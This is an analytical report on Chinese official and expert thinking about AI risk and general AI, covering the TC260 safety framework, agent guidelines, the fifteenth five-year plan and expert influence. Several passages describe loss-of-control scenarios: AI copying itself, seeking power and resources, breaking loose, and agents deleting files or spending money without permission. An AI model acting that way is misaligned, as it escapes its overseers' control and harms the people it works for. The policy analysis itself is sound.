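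Party editors now seem to treat an AI threat to human survival as a respectable subject, consistent with Xi's own words. This leaves officials free to take up the subject but does not require them to.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Regulators described loss of control earlier and in more detail than the Party press did. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe the drafting committee, TC260, as China's most influential AI standards body, and read its framework as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand the risks. The framework is therefore a better guide to expert opinion near the government than to the Politburo's views.

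TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, each with a more specific account of losing control of AI. The first version mentioned that AI might copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power. Self-awareness is a strange thing to find in a regulatory document, though it makes more sense alongside the warnings of Chinese scientists such as Zhang Bo and Zeng, who also connect the worst outcomes with consciousness. It is the least useful part of the scenario for a regulator, because nobody knows how to check whether a program is self-aware, whereas an inspector can check whether it has copied itself to another server.

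In the second version, of September 2025, the drafters added a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, which would come before AI acquired resources and sought power. This is harder for regulators because, if the leap comes first, a regulator who waits for signs of copying or resource-gathering will face a system already much more capable than the one developers tested. The drafters also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to AsiaOne, the later expert commentary on the regulator's website described the principle as a guard against threats to human survival and development, and outlined a possible case of AI "breaking loose".

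Recursive self-improvement is the main addition in the third version, published on 14 September 2026. The 2025 version envisaged a leap without giving a cause. The 2026 preface points to one and refers to present signs of it, whereas the first version spoke only of a future that could not be ruled out. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) also highlights the warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. Chinese standards experts now describe as a risk much the same process that executives such as Tang Jie are trying to bring about.

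The framework does not forbid recursive self-improvement. Three days after TC260 published the third version, Tang announced Zhipu's first result in the field, which would have been unlikely if the framework were a binding ban. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the Cyberspace Administration of China, after issuing rules on generative AI, did not hurry to make more binding law and has instead kept its influence through TC260's annual updates. Geopolitechs also observes that scholars and commentators debate AI governance intensely but apparently have limited influence on policy.

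Although the framework has no legal force, developers can learn from it which risks regulators are thinking about and which standards may come next. Sheehan and Singer describe the second version as a roadmap for standards. The sentence in its preface about an intelligence leap could eventually lead to a required test, though there is little evidence of this so far.

The regulator has been firmer about AI agents, which are already on sale. Under the joint guidelines of May 2026, developers must improve how they block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its autonomous decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and system vulnerabilities. An agent that deletes the wrong files or spends money without permission would qualify, even though the phrase sounds like the scenario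 in the framework. Rules for such failures would be useful whether or not anybody believed in superintelligence.

Outside scrutiny is mostly optional. Chinese standards allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments and anticipate that outside researchers will test and audit open models. Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed this.

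### A safety association and plans for emergencies

Several countries set up government AI safety institutes after the 2023 summit in Britain. Concordia AI reports that leading Chinese institutions launched China's counterpart, the China AI Safety & Development Association, at the Paris summit in February 2025. It is an association of existing institutions, not a new regulator, and its name includes "development" as well as "safety".

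The association was launched in front of foreign governments that wanted a Chinese partner to talk to about frontier risks, which suggests that it was meant to fill that role. An association meant mainly to inspect Chinese laboratories would more naturally have begun in Beijing, with powers to inspect. This doesn't mean that it exists only for show, since scientists who work on safety in China are the obvious people to represent the country abroad.

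The World AI Cooperation Organisation is even less focused on safety. Xinhua's commentator calls it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and says it is meant to help developing countries build and apply the technology faster.

Emergency planning has a stronger domestic origin. Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response at the Politburo session in April 2025, fifteen months before he presented the same list to an international audience in Shanghai. Qing Yuan repeated the list and suggested using AI throughout the system, from watching for threats to responding to them. The agent guidelines apply a smaller version of the idea to companies, which should prepare for recovery as well as prevention.

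Such a system would suit many AI accidents. If an agent broke out of a test and attacked a hospital network, officials would need to find out quickly, trace the agent, cut its access and repair the damage, much as they would after any cyberattack. In an intelligence explosion, however, the AI system might become better than the responders at all of these tasks. The response would then depend almost entirely on early warning, and someone would need the authority to stop a valuable training run on uncertain evidence. In its formula, the leadership doesn't say who would have that authority.

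### Real fear, or language for foreigners?

China's leaders may fear losing control of AI, or officials may talk about safety to look responsible, win over developing countries and give Washington less reason to restrict China's access to chips. Knowing who each text was written for helps to judge which explanation fits it better.

| Text | Main readers | Danger described |
|---|---|---|
| Wu Zhaohui in Britain, November 2023 | Foreign governments | AI outside human control |
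| Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Chinese developers and regulators | AI that leaps ahead, copies itself and seeks power |
| Ding Xuexiang at Davos, January 2025 | Foreign officials and executives | Unrestrained competition |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | Chinese officials | Risks in general |
| Li Qiang in Shanghai, July 2025 | Foreign guests and Chinese industry | Imbalance between development and security |
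| Zeng Yi in the *People's Daily*, January 2026 | The Chinese public | Superintelligence with the wrong goals |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Chinese developers | Agents that misbehave |
| Xi Jinping in Shanghai, July 2026 | Foreign guests and the Chinese public | AI outside human control |
| Chen Yixin's essay, September 2026 | Chinese officials | American models, and threats to Party rule |
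| Qing Yuan in *Qiushi*, November 2026 | Party members and officials | AI that threatens human survival |

Official Chinese language about AI is milder when foreigners are listening, which suggests that the more alarming statements are not mainly meant for them. Ding and Li spoke about competition and balance, while the passages on power-seeking machines and human survival appeared in Chinese, in a standards document and a Party journal that few foreigners read. Foreign specialists do translate such texts, and Chinese editors know this, so *Qiushi*'s editors may have had foreign readers in mind too. But the government did not bring up superintelligence at Davos, as it probably would have if it wanted to convince the audience there that it feared the technology.

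The dates slightly support the other reading. TC260 published the third version of its framework in September, shortly before US–China talks, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* asked what the framework revealed "before Xi meets Trump". The *Qiushi* article came out three days before the two men met again in November. But TC260 had also published in September in both earlier years, and *Qiushi* comes out on the 1st and 16th of every month. The editors could still have picked the article because of the meeting, but then it is odd that the website reissued it for Chinese readers eight days after the meeting ended.

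A government that really feared an intelligence explosion should also be willing to give something up to prevent one, and the evidence of that is weaker. Beijing has asked no Chinese company to slow down. When American executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, it dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke. That response is understandable from a country that believes it is behind, since a pause would preserve the leader's advantage. But it also shows that, for now, Beijing worries more about falling behind than about what might happen at the frontier of AI development.

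Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has written more openly about his fears of AI than any other senior official. His essay of 13 September 2026 appeared in *China Cyberspace*, an outlet of the internet regulator. He warned that advanced models under American control, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information systems. He also warned that AI could threaten the Party's hold on power and the country's political stability, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party rule* (2026).

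Foreign commentators have concentrated on that second warning. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, argued that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart, long before any rogue agent tries to kill them. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a commentary in the French journal *Le Grand Continent*, concluded that the Party worries most about its control of the political process. It noted that Chinese leaders and technology bosses had said little about runaway AI while their American counterparts were calling for a slowdown.

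This is probably right about priorities, though a security minister has a professional reason to stress political threats, and a science minister might have written a different essay. The two fears also overlap, because a Party that claims to lead everything has reason to worry about a machine outside anyone's control. Concordia AI cites an expert at a leading Chinese security think tank who put loss of control alongside the danger that new technology could cause the great powers to misjudge each other. This suggests that people who study conventional security threats have started to take loss of control seriously too.

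The fear looks real, but it is strongest among the scientists and standards experts who have thought about it longest. Among the leadership, it appears as a general demand for human control, alongside more pressing worries about American power and social order. Foreign policy helps explain why this demand appears so often in speeches abroad, but not why censors let frightening warnings about AI circulate at home. On 10 September, in the same week that China was rejecting American "fearmongering", the website of the state newspaper *Guangming Daily* carried a *Global Times* report, translated by Cowhig, that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

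## What China's formal plans say about general AI

Formal plans and directives assign work to officials, which speeches and *Qiushi* articles do not. Four of these documents, and one sentence from a Politburo meeting, are relevant to whether the state aims at AGI. The table translates 通用人工智能 as "general AI" because specialists disagree about whether the term means AGI.

| Document | Issuer | Wording | Targets, money or deadlines | Superintelligence or autonomous evolution |
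|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | State Council | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 ("mathematical models and theory of data-driven general AI") | Industry output for 2020, 2025 and 2030; nothing for general AI | No |
| Summary of a meeting, April 2023 | Politburo | 要重视通用人工智能发展 ("attach importance to the development of general AI") | None | No |
| Beijing's measures on general AI, May 2023 | City government | 探索通用人工智能新路径 ("explore new paths to general AI") | Support for computing power, data and research; no target for what AI should be able to do | No |
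| AI+ policy, August 2025 | State Council | The term does not appear | Adoption rates for 2027 and 2030 | No |
| Fifteenth five-year plan, March 2026 | National People's Congress, on a State Council draft | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore development paths for general AI") | None for general AI | No |

### From the 2017 plan to AI+

The State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017, when even the most impressive AI systems could each do only one thing, such as play Go. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) introduces it as a "seminal document". According to MacroPolo's *ChinAI Archive*, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry's output was to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and more than 1 trillion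 by 2030. OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan* gives a further target of 10 trillion yuan for related industries by 2030.

General AI has a much smaller place in the plan, as one topic in a list of basic theory to research. Johnson also quotes the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力), and concludes that the plan made "generalizable intelligence" a core research target. But generalisation is a textbook term in machine learning for doing well on examples not seen in training, as a good spam filter does. AGI would need this ability to an extreme degree, but many researchers try to improve it with no interest in AGI.

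The Politburo used the term "general AI" on 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, at a regular meeting on the economy. According to the official summary, it told officials to attach importance to developing general AI, create a good environment for innovation and guard against risks. The sentence before this one in the summary was about electric cars, charging points and the power grid. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls the meeting a study session, but the Politburo's two study sessions on AI were in 2018 and 2025. The sentence on general AI is the closest the top leadership has come to publicly endorsing AGI, but whether it is an endorsement depends on the translation.

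Beijing's city government put general AI in the title of its measures a month later. Besides pooled computing power and open datasets, it promised money for research on large models, platforms for evaluating general AI, and operating systems and compilers (programs that turn code into instructions for chips). Johnson calls the measures the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. But the city also planned to apply general AI in government, medicine, finance and self-driving cars under a plan that ran only to 2025, which suggests that officials meant technology that already existed. One section heading also refers to 大模型等通用人工智能技术体系, a system of "large models and other general AI technology", which classes the language models of 2023 as general AI.

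Other local governments used the term just as loosely. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a general AI contest for more than 120 companies in Ulanqab and opened a centre for combining general AI with industry. In April 2025 Shanghai divided general AI into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence, although "scientific intelligence" means AI for research, which is a specialised use. Shanghai seems to have used "general AI" as a label for whatever was new in the field.

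The AI+ policy of August 2025 does not use the term "general AI". Concordia AI describes the 2026 five-year plan as the first major national document to use it since the Politburo did in 2023, which implies that the AI+ policy did not. Johnson searches the policy for signs of AGI but quotes no passage that contains the term, and refers instead to "AGI-adjacent capabilities".

The AI+ policy opens grandly, with the State Council hoping that AI will reshape how people work and live and bring about a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces. It says China should have entered a new stage of the intelligent economy and intelligent society by 2035. But its numerical targets are for the adoption of devices and agents. The five-year plan later listed AI phones, AI computers and intelligent robots as examples of these devices, so China could get much of the way to the 90 per cent target for 2030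 if people replaced their old phones with AI ones.

### The full text of the five-year plan

China's fifteenth five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the plan of 2021, according to a count by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments. Only one of those mentions is part of the phrase 通用人工智能 (general AI), in a section on models and algorithms in the twelfth of 62 chapters. The plan encourages innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence (many machines acting together), and adds at the end of the same sentence that China should explore development paths for general AI. It then calls for developing general-purpose large models alongside models for particular industries.

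Commentators have paid less attention to a phrase in a box on frontier science, where the drafters call for building "brain-like general intelligence systems" (类脑通用智能系统). "Build" (构建) is firmer than "explore", and the idea resembles the brain-like machine that Huang Tiejun and his co-authors proposed in 2019. But the drafters list this goal last in an item on brain science, after new treatments for brain disease, and give no date or measure of success for it.

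The plan mentions neither superintelligence nor autonomous evolution. The word 进化 ("evolution") occurs once, in a passage on robots. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation, renders the phrase as "collaborative training and evolution integrating virtual and physical worlds". This fits the Chinese interest in machines that learn through physical experience, but it does not suggest that they would do so without human direction. The plan also uses 自主迭代 ("autonomous iteration") in reference to the mobile Internet of Things. The term sounds like Eddie Wu's self-iteration, but 自主 probably means that China should develop the technology itself, as in *zizhu kekong*.

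The plan doesn't support merging humans with machines either. It includes brain-computer interfaces among the industries of the future, but the uses it lists are diagnosing and treating brain disease, helping patients recover movement and monitoring health. It also proposes exploring a system in which "natural persons, digital humans and intelligent robots" work together on public security. Digital humans (数字人) are computer-generated characters, not people who have uploaded their minds.

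None of the plan's 20 numerical indicators concerns AGI, computing power or model capabilities. The closest is a target to raise the core digital industries' share of GDP from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent. The eight binding indicators cover schooling, the environment, grain and energy. The other 12 are "anticipatory", including growth in research spending of more than 7 per cent a year. AGI therefore has no binding target, but neither do other technologies.

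Under the final chapter, officials must assign responsibility for the binding indicators to particular bodies. They should pursue the anticipatory indicators, along with industrial development in general, by creating favourable policies, institutions and laws. Exploring general AI most naturally counts as industrial development, so officials are unlikely to fail an assessment because China has not found a path to it.

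*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that planners who gave AGI less than half a sentence in a 140-page document probably don't understand what it would mean. A commenter on the post thinks the mention will still commit state resources, because five-year plans usually influence which provincial leaders win promotion. That is a good reason to take the plan seriously, but it applies best to measurable goals.

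The plan's economic targets suggest that its drafters do not expect that by 2030 there will be AGI, meaning machines that could match people across most mental tasks. They want urban unemployment below 5.5 per cent, a gradual rise in the retirement age and, by 2035, the income per head of a moderately developed country. AGI would upset nearly all of these projections. The drafters take AI's effect on jobs seriously and plan surveys, retraining and support for workers, but they do not plan for an upheaval on that scale. The government might leave such an upheaval out of a public plan to avoid alarming people, so the omission is only moderate evidence of what the drafters expect.

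The drafters take a similarly ordinary view of the dangers. Concordia AI points out that the only specific AI risks in the plan are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Six months earlier, TC260 had warned of a sudden leap in machine intelligence. Concordia AI thinks it makes sense for a five-year plan to focus on general measures, such as monitoring and emergency response, that would apply to many risks.

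### AGI or general-purpose AI?

The translation dispute is about 通用, since everyone agrees that 人工智能 means AI. In ordinary Chinese, 通用 describes something usable everywhere or for many purposes. In the five-year plan, it describes, among other things, the national common language, general-purpose computers for satellites and a universal quantum computer, which the drafters contrast with special-purpose (专用) ones. None of these has to resemble a human. Judging by the word alone, "general-purpose AI" is the more natural translation.

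But the English term is no more explicit. A LessWrong commenter observes that nothing in the words "artificial general intelligence" implies a machine better than people at every mental task. The comparison with people comes from how researchers define the term. A translator who writes "AGI" may therefore be correct and still mislead readers, who will assume a standard that the Chinese drafters may not have intended.

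Some Chinese specialists clearly have AGI in mind. Zhu Songchun's institute, BIGAI, has 通用人工智能 in its name and aims to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. CSET's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, refers to China's "quest" for AGI and puts the Chinese term first among the subjects that foreigners misunderstand. The state news agency Xinhua also uses the stronger English phrase, "artificial general intelligence", in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), a report on the draft five-year plan. This is some evidence that the planners mean AGI, because Xinhua could have picked a milder expression, but the translator may just have used the standard equivalent.

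The writer Johanna Costigan, however, argues in DigiChina's forum that the term in the five-year plan means "general-purpose" AI. On this reading, "general" refers to the tool's range of uses, whereas American definitions usually stress humanlike intelligence. Concordia AI accepts either translation but warns that the Chinese term doesn't necessarily carry the connotations of "AGI".

One article sides with Costigan on the 2017 plan and denies that building AGI was among its goals. The LessWrong commenter who recommended the article said it makes a compelling case for translating the phrase as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", but later called the phrase "genuinely ambiguous" and thought it could refer to something like AGI. The article's claim about the plan's goals does not depend on the translation, because the State Council wanted researchers to study the mathematics of general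 AI, and a government can fund that research without having decided to build the technology.

What the drafters meant also seems to have changed over time, so the surrounding text has to decide each case:

- In 2017 no general-purpose model of today's kind existed. The phrase probably referred to a distant possibility, which makes "AGI" a reasonable translation of a very modest research item.
- In April 2023 the Politburo was talking about industries, and ChatGPT had just made general-purpose models famous. "General-purpose AI" fits better.
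- Beijing's measures of May 2023 cover both senses. The city wanted to apply large models at once, and also to look for new paths through robots and brain-inspired systems.
- In 2026 the evidence within the passage conflicts. The next sentence uses 通用 for general-purpose models, which favours the weaker sense. But those models already existed, so China had no need to explore a path to them.

In the five-year plan, the drafters probably meant something beyond today's models, because they had a separate term for general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and used it a few words later. How far beyond is unclear, because the sentence does not set human ability as the standard. The drafters also did not use *qiang rengong zhineng* ("strong AI"), which Liu and colleagues had used in 2021 for a machine that might have a soul.

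### Does "frontier" mean AGI?

Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, thinks that AGI is central to Beijing's strategy. Johnson describes two parts of this strategy, making breakthroughs in the most advanced models and spreading AI through the economy. Each helps the other, because widespread use brings in money and political support, and breakthroughs give China control of the technology. Johnson is right that a government can pursue both, and that the AI+ policy's emphasis on applications does not show indifference to AGI.

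But the argument needs evidence that the breakthroughs Beijing wants include AGI, and most of the official texts don't mention AGI. Johnson claims that in the Party's usage "frontier" has "always encompassed AGI models", and so counts Xi's 2018 call for scientists to explore AI's frontiers, and later language about basic theory, as support for AGI.

This is the weakest step in Johnson's argument. The passages Johnson quotes from the 2017 plan as evidence list research topics but do not define the frontier. Even if frontier research includes AGI, a government can order frontier research without ordering anyone to build AGI. Johnson also quotes the term 通用人工智能 from the 2017 plan, then contradicts that evidence by writing that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" it by name.

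The five-year plan further weakens the case that general AI is state policy, because it specifies what counts as frontier work in AI. The AI item in its box on frontier science lists high-performance chips, reliable software, new model architectures, explainable algorithms, data governance and safety technology, but not general AI. General AI is also missing from the plan's list of future industries, which includes nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and sixth-generation mobile networks.

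Johnson similarly treats a plan for large models as a plan for AGI. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to plan general-purpose and industry-specific large models together (统筹布局通用大模型和行业专用大模型). It wanted manufacturers to use large models at every stage of production, which they can do with the models they already have. Johnson nevertheless concludes that AGI "had been written into the operating system of national industrial strategy". Johnson calls the AI+ targets "AGI-linked" for much the same reason, but the link is only that agents and AGI are both advanced AI.

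Johnson wrote five months before the five-year plan came out, so some of Johnson's predictions can be checked against it. Johnson expected more prescriptive short-run targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents, but the plan has no numerical target for any of them. It does call for a system to evaluate models' capabilities. However, the drafters only ask officials to study the case for building (论证建设) very large computing clusters, which matter most to anyone hoping to reach AGI by training ever bigger models. Johnson also expected general AI to become a more explicit part of national policy, and the term did reach the highest level of planning. That would be surprising if Beijing had no interest in the idea.

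A secret AGI programme could exist without leaving a trace in these documents. But the documents would then not be evidence for it, and Johnson's argument relies on them.

### How much caution is there in "explore"?

Kendra Schaefer, head of technology research at the consultancy Trivium China, writes in *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* that China "sort of" has an AGI agenda. Schaefer reads the word "explore" in the plan as a hedge, since Beijing may not be convinced that building larger models is the only route to more general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept. Concordia AI likewise thinks that "exploring pathways" does not imply a near date or confidence in any single approach.

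The other verbs in the plan support part of this reading. The same section calls for China to "accelerate breakthroughs" in AI's basic theory and core technologies, which is much firmer wording. The plan uses its strongest language, "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs", for fields that include chips, machine tools, scientific instruments and basic software. Elsewhere it uses "explore" for spring and autumn school holidays, a longer period of compulsory education and a certification scheme for products aimed at the elderly.

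Those examples also show that the hedge reading is weakest on motive, because "explore" is too routine to show why the drafters chose it. Nobody doubts that an autumn holiday is possible, so applying the word to AGI need not express doubt about AGI. Its use shows only that the centre has not settled on a policy.

Schaefer's suggestion about larger models needs other evidence, and the plan contains some. Its drafters support several kinds of AI at once and ask for more efficient ways to train models. But a shortage of advanced chips would lead them to the same choices, and in DigiChina's forum Schaefer attributes the plan's emphasis on efficient computing to American export controls.

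Trivium China also calls the phrase the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The same characters appear in the 2017 plan, so this can be true only if they meant something weaker then. If anything, the surrounding text suggests they meant something stronger in 2017, when general-purpose models did not yet exist. Concordia AI avoids this problem by claiming only that the term had not appeared at this level since 2023.

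A cautious or brief mention can also be the start of a much larger policy. The premier's annual work report of March 2024 mentioned AI+ only briefly. By August 2025 AI+ was the subject of a State Council directive, and by March 2026 it had its own programme in the five-year plan. If general AI is following the same course, it should soon appear in annual plans and local targets.

There is little sign of this so far. Costigan notes that the premier's March 2026 work report does not mention AGI, and infers that officials see it as worth exploring over five years but not urgent enough for a single year's agenda. At the same session of the legislature, the head of the national planning agency cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The State Council set the same figure for related industries in 2017, before the recent excitement about AGI.

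Local plans set similar numerical targets. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's AI plan, aims for a core industry worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030 and copies the national adoption target of 90 per cent. An earlier draft, Chongqing Development and Reform Commission's *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*, had a section on speeding up the "endogenous evolution" of agents (智能体内生进化). This is closer to autonomous evolution than anything in the national documents. The section follows others on computing power, data and models in a chapter on technical foundations, so it probably refers to software agents that improve as people use them.

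## How far a public statement predicts policy

### How expert opinion reaches officials

Officials seldom invent phrases like "endogenous evolution". In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Sheehan followed each part of two sets of rules back to its origin and found that many ideas in Chinese AI policy start with academics, journalists or companies.

Sheehan compares policymaking to a funnel with four layers. Events in the economy and society create a need for policy. Xi's outlook and Party ideology shape how officials understand the problem. In the "world of ideas", academics, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue about what to do. Then the ministries and Party bodies write the text. Ideas often move back and forth between these layers, and Sheehan concludes that public debate gives officials ideas to draw on but doesn't fully determine what they write.

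The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online, are an example of this process. The Party was worried that news apps had taken over deciding which stories people read. In 2020 a magazine article, based on research by sociologists, described how delivery companies' algorithms put couriers in danger. A public outcry followed, and within a year regulators had added protections for workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. In the later rules on synthetic media, technology companies persuaded regulators to write "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfakes", which sounded more sinister. The sociologists and companies influenced details of the rules, but the purpose of both sets was still the Party's own, to control online content.

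Sheehan studied one regulator's rules for products already in use, but a national plan to develop a technology may start higher up in government. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, compares Chinese policymaking to a champagne pyramid, which fills from the top. The two accounts are compatible if leaders choose the purpose and experts supply much of the content. Whether to aim at superintelligence is a question of purpose, on which experts probably have the least influence.

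### What experts can say, and when

A scientist's statement may be candid and may influence policy if it comes before the leadership has settled its view, but once a policy is out, the same statement may only repeat it. Logogram suggests that some experts may also discuss AI safety mainly to be seen among the world's farsighted scientists, and that this is most likely for people who took up the subject recently and have said little of substance about it. That description fits Huang Tiejun poorly, since he has written about machines surpassing humans since 2015.

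Lecturers at Politburo study sessions have very little freedom over what they say. According to ChinaTalk, Party officials choose the expert and then work on the lecture with him until it suits the leader's priorities. One professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 said the preparation took more than three months, and there can be as many as three dress rehearsals. The sessions usually confirm and publicise a view the leader already holds, but they can still indicate later policy. For example, the industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain quoted a 2019 study session.

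Leaders can also adopt a phrase from experts and change its meaning. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who has lectured at three study sessions, was the lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good". Scientists used the same language in a joint statement in Venice in 2024. In April 2025 Xi said that AI could be an "international public good", and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, writing in DigiChina's forum on the session, thinks the term was directly borrowed. ChinaTalk finds the influence plausible but notes that Xi used the term differently. The scientists meant that preventing disasters benefits everyone, whereas Xi was discussing how to help developing countries use AI and meant that the technology itself benefits everyone.

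### Zheng Nanning and hybrid intelligence

In February 2017, Zheng Nanning and colleagues argued in *混合-增强智能* ("Hybrid-augmented intelligence") that no machine, however intelligent, could completely replace people, because so many human problems are uncertain and open-ended. They proposed combining human and machine intelligence either by keeping people "in the loop" to work with the machine or by building a model of human cognition, including intuition, into the machine.

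Five months later the State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, whose Chinese text lists human-machine augmented intelligence as one of five priorities. That November Zheng told the *People's Daily* that hybrid intelligence was an important answer to the social problems AI would bring, and *Science and Technology Review* reprinted the remark. The Ministry of Science and Technology's 2020 call for projects, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, lists hybrid intelligence as one of five main directions. It offers about 560 million yuan of central funds for 22 research tasks across the whole programme.

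Members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering had proposed the same five directions in 2016, after conversations with Zheng, Gao Wen and others. So although Zheng's paper looks like the source of the policy, it may have filled out a programme that his colleagues were already recommending to the government.

Officials adopted the research direction and funded it. They did not have to accept Zheng's reason for it, that machines will never fully replace people, and the ministry's statement of aims does not include that reason. A government could fund this research while hoping to build machines that work without human involvement.

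Hybrid intelligence was no longer prominent by the time Zheng lectured to the Politburo in April 2025. The official account, in CSET's translation, says that he put forward "suggestions for work" but doesn't list them, and Xi's reported remarks don't mention hybrid intelligence. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* finds that the main novelty was Xi's support for an innovation system led by companies instead of universities and state institutes. Xi did combine basic research with applications, which Zheng had recommended since 2016, but many other people had recommended it too.

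Zheng has also said for years that one of the field's great challenges is to give machines self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behaviour. Nothing in the official account supports reading this as a clue to what the Politburo wants. Zheng is a specialist in computer vision from an older school of machine learning, and Helen Toner of CSET, writing in DigiChina's forum, thinks the choice of such a speaker suggests that the Politburo had no special interest in the newest developments.

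### Gao Wen's lecture came after the plan

Gao Wen lectured to the Politburo in October 2018, 15 months after the State Council published the plan. He was also one of the plan's official advisers. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists him among the 27 members of a committee that the science ministry set up in November 2017 to advise on major AI projects. His lecture is therefore poor evidence that an expert persuaded the leadership of anything.

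The official account, which DigiChina translated, records only that Gao explained the subject and gave his opinions and suggestions. Xi then asked for stronger basic theory, core technologies under Chinese control and wider use of AI in medicine, transport and government. This was all consistent with the plan. We can't tell which points, if any, came from Gao, or which of his suggestions Xi ignored.

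Gao's best-known statement on AGI came later, in the 2021 paper that warned of machines escaping control. None of the specific dangers described in that paper appears in the account of Xi's 2025 speech. Xi did call AI's risks "unprecedented" and ask for early warning and emergency response. But Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI point out in DigiChina's forum that China's 2021 ethics guidelines and its national emergency plan already contained similar mechanisms, so scientists who worry about AGI need not have prompted the request.

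ChinaTalk treats the 2021 paper as a sign that Xi's chosen experts take the risks seriously. But officials picked Gao in 2018, so they couldn't have chosen him because of the paper. Gao also directs a Shenzhen laboratory with military ties, and one could just as easily cite that as evidence that Xi prefers experts who would race ahead.

### Zhu Songchun gets an institute but not a moonshot

Zhu Songchun's appeal to put AGI on a level with "two bombs, one satellite" is probably the most quoted Chinese statement on the subject. He made it in March 2023 as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets alongside the legislature. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'*, Zhu compared AGI's influence to that of an "atomic bomb" in information technology and expected it to disrupt military affairs, industry and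 government. He wanted the state to plan Chinese-controlled clusters of research, industry and investment funds covering the whole field.

BIGAI had existed for more than two years by then, so this appeal can't explain its founding. State support may instead have prompted the appeal, since the director of a state-backed AGI institute has good reason to ask for more support for AGI. In 2020 the state had accepted a narrower task for BIGAI, which Johnson describes as basic research. The state also backed Zhu's preference for learning from little data. According to CSET, BIGAI recruited some 30 leading scientists who had trained in the United States and Britain.

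Eight weeks after Zhu's appeal, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to general AI, and Beijing's measures followed in May. Zhu's appeal was only one possible influence on these decisions. ChatGPT had startled many people, and other delegates made requests at the same meetings. Liu Qingfeng, the president of the voice-recognition company iFlytek, wanted a public computing platform for large models. Kou Gang, a professor in Chengdu, wanted to link the country's computing centres into one network. Beijing's plan to pool computing power resembles their proposals more than Zhu's.

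No public document gives AGI the same priority as China's bomb programme. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, writes in DigiChina's forum that after ChatGPT's release the government worked on access to computing power and data "instead of placing key resources behind handpicked AGI champions". BIGAI is a partial exception, but it is only one institute and far smaller than a national mobilisation.

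Zhu had compared AGI to the atomic bomb a year earlier, but his language then moved towards the government's. In March 2024, the state broadcaster CGTN (2024) reported him as calling AGI a typical representative of the leadership's "new quality productive forces", which presents it as a source of economic growth. He still disagreed about the science. In a January 2025 speech that CSET translated as *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, he criticised the concentration on large language models and urged China to try several paths at once. He may have had some success with training too, because Zhuang, in *China plans AI academies to supply talent for global tech competition*, cites him as saying that Beijing and Shanghai would get independent AI academies.

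### The pause that Huang Tiejun supported

In March 2023, Huang Tiejun signed the letter calling for a pause on training AI models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused to stop. As head of BAAI, Huang was one of the best-placed AI scientists in China at the time.

China adopted no part of the proposal. About five weeks after it appeared, the Politburo issued its instruction to develop general AI, and in May the city that had backed Huang's institute promised money for research on large models. China would have lost little by endorsing the proposal, because no Chinese laboratory had a model as strong as GPT-4 and a pause would have given them time to catch up.

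Huang's signing of the letter is an imperfect test of his influence, because signing a letter to the whole world is a weaker form of advocacy than submitting a proposal to a Chinese advisory body. Still, an analyst who treated the head of a state-backed institute as a guide to policy in April 2023 would have wrongly predicted a slowdown.

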